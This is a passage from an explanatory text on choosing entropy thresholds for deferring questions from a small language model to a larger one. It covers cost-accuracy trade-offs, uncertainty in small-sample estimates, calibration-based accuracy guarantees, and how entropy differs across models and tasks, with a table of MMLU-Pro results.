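If a call must avoid at least 0.1 errors to be worthwhile, the threshold should be 1 bit. If it must avoid at least 0.3, the threshold should be 0.5 bits. The threshold depends on the gain from the questions closest to it, not the average gain across all deferred questions. Deferring all 170 questions below 2 bits would avoid 0.28 errors per call on average, but the calls between 1 and 2 bits would avoid fewer than 0.1 errors each on average. Bouchard proves a general version of this for longer cascades. At the best settings, the last question deferred at each stage gives the same accuracy gain per unit of cost.

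These estimates are rough when the groups are small. If the large model corrects 12 of the 40 answers in the second row and makes 4 correct ones wrong, the 95% interval for the errors avoided per call runs from about 0.01 to 0.39. The user should also test the thresholds on questions that were not used to choose them. In one of Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiments, even a small network for deciding when to defer, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, fitted its training data too closely and did worse on new images.

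Some methods choose the threshold to meet a target accuracy instead of a cost. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes a method by Jung and colleagues that uses calibration data to guarantee a minimum accuracy. The method reduced the use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%. Such a guarantee applies only if future questions resemble the calibration data.

Thresholds also don't carry over from one pair of models to another, because models with similar abilities can have very different entropies. Goncharov and colleagues measured this on MMLU-Pro before any training. They scaled entropy so that 1 means an even spread over the whole vocabulary, which is about 17 bits for these models:

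| Model | Accuracy | Average scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9% | 0.119 |
| Phi-4-mini | 37.8% | 0.110 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.2% | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.2% | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 0.013 |

Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5 3B are about equally accurate, but Phi-4-mini's average entropy is almost four times as high. A threshold that suits Phi-4-mini would make Qwen2.5 3B look confident on most questions. Qwen2.5 3B's average entropy is also close to that of the 72-billion-parameter version, which is 18 points more accurate, so comparing their entropies reveals little about the gap in accuracy.

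The task also matters. In Fu and colleagues' data, 2.8% of the tokens in maths solutions were divergent, compared with 9.7% in answers to general questions. Further training also changes a model's entropy, so Goncharov and colleagues remeasured the small model's entropy before every round.

A user who can't collect trusted answers for a new pair can at least set the share of queries to defer, for example the 10% with the highest small-model entropy. This controls compute use but not the error rate. Fu and colleagues similarly chose a threshold that gave an average of 6 billion parameters per token on their validation set. With the same threshold, the average was 5.1 billion on programming problems and 6.3 billion on graduate-level science questions.
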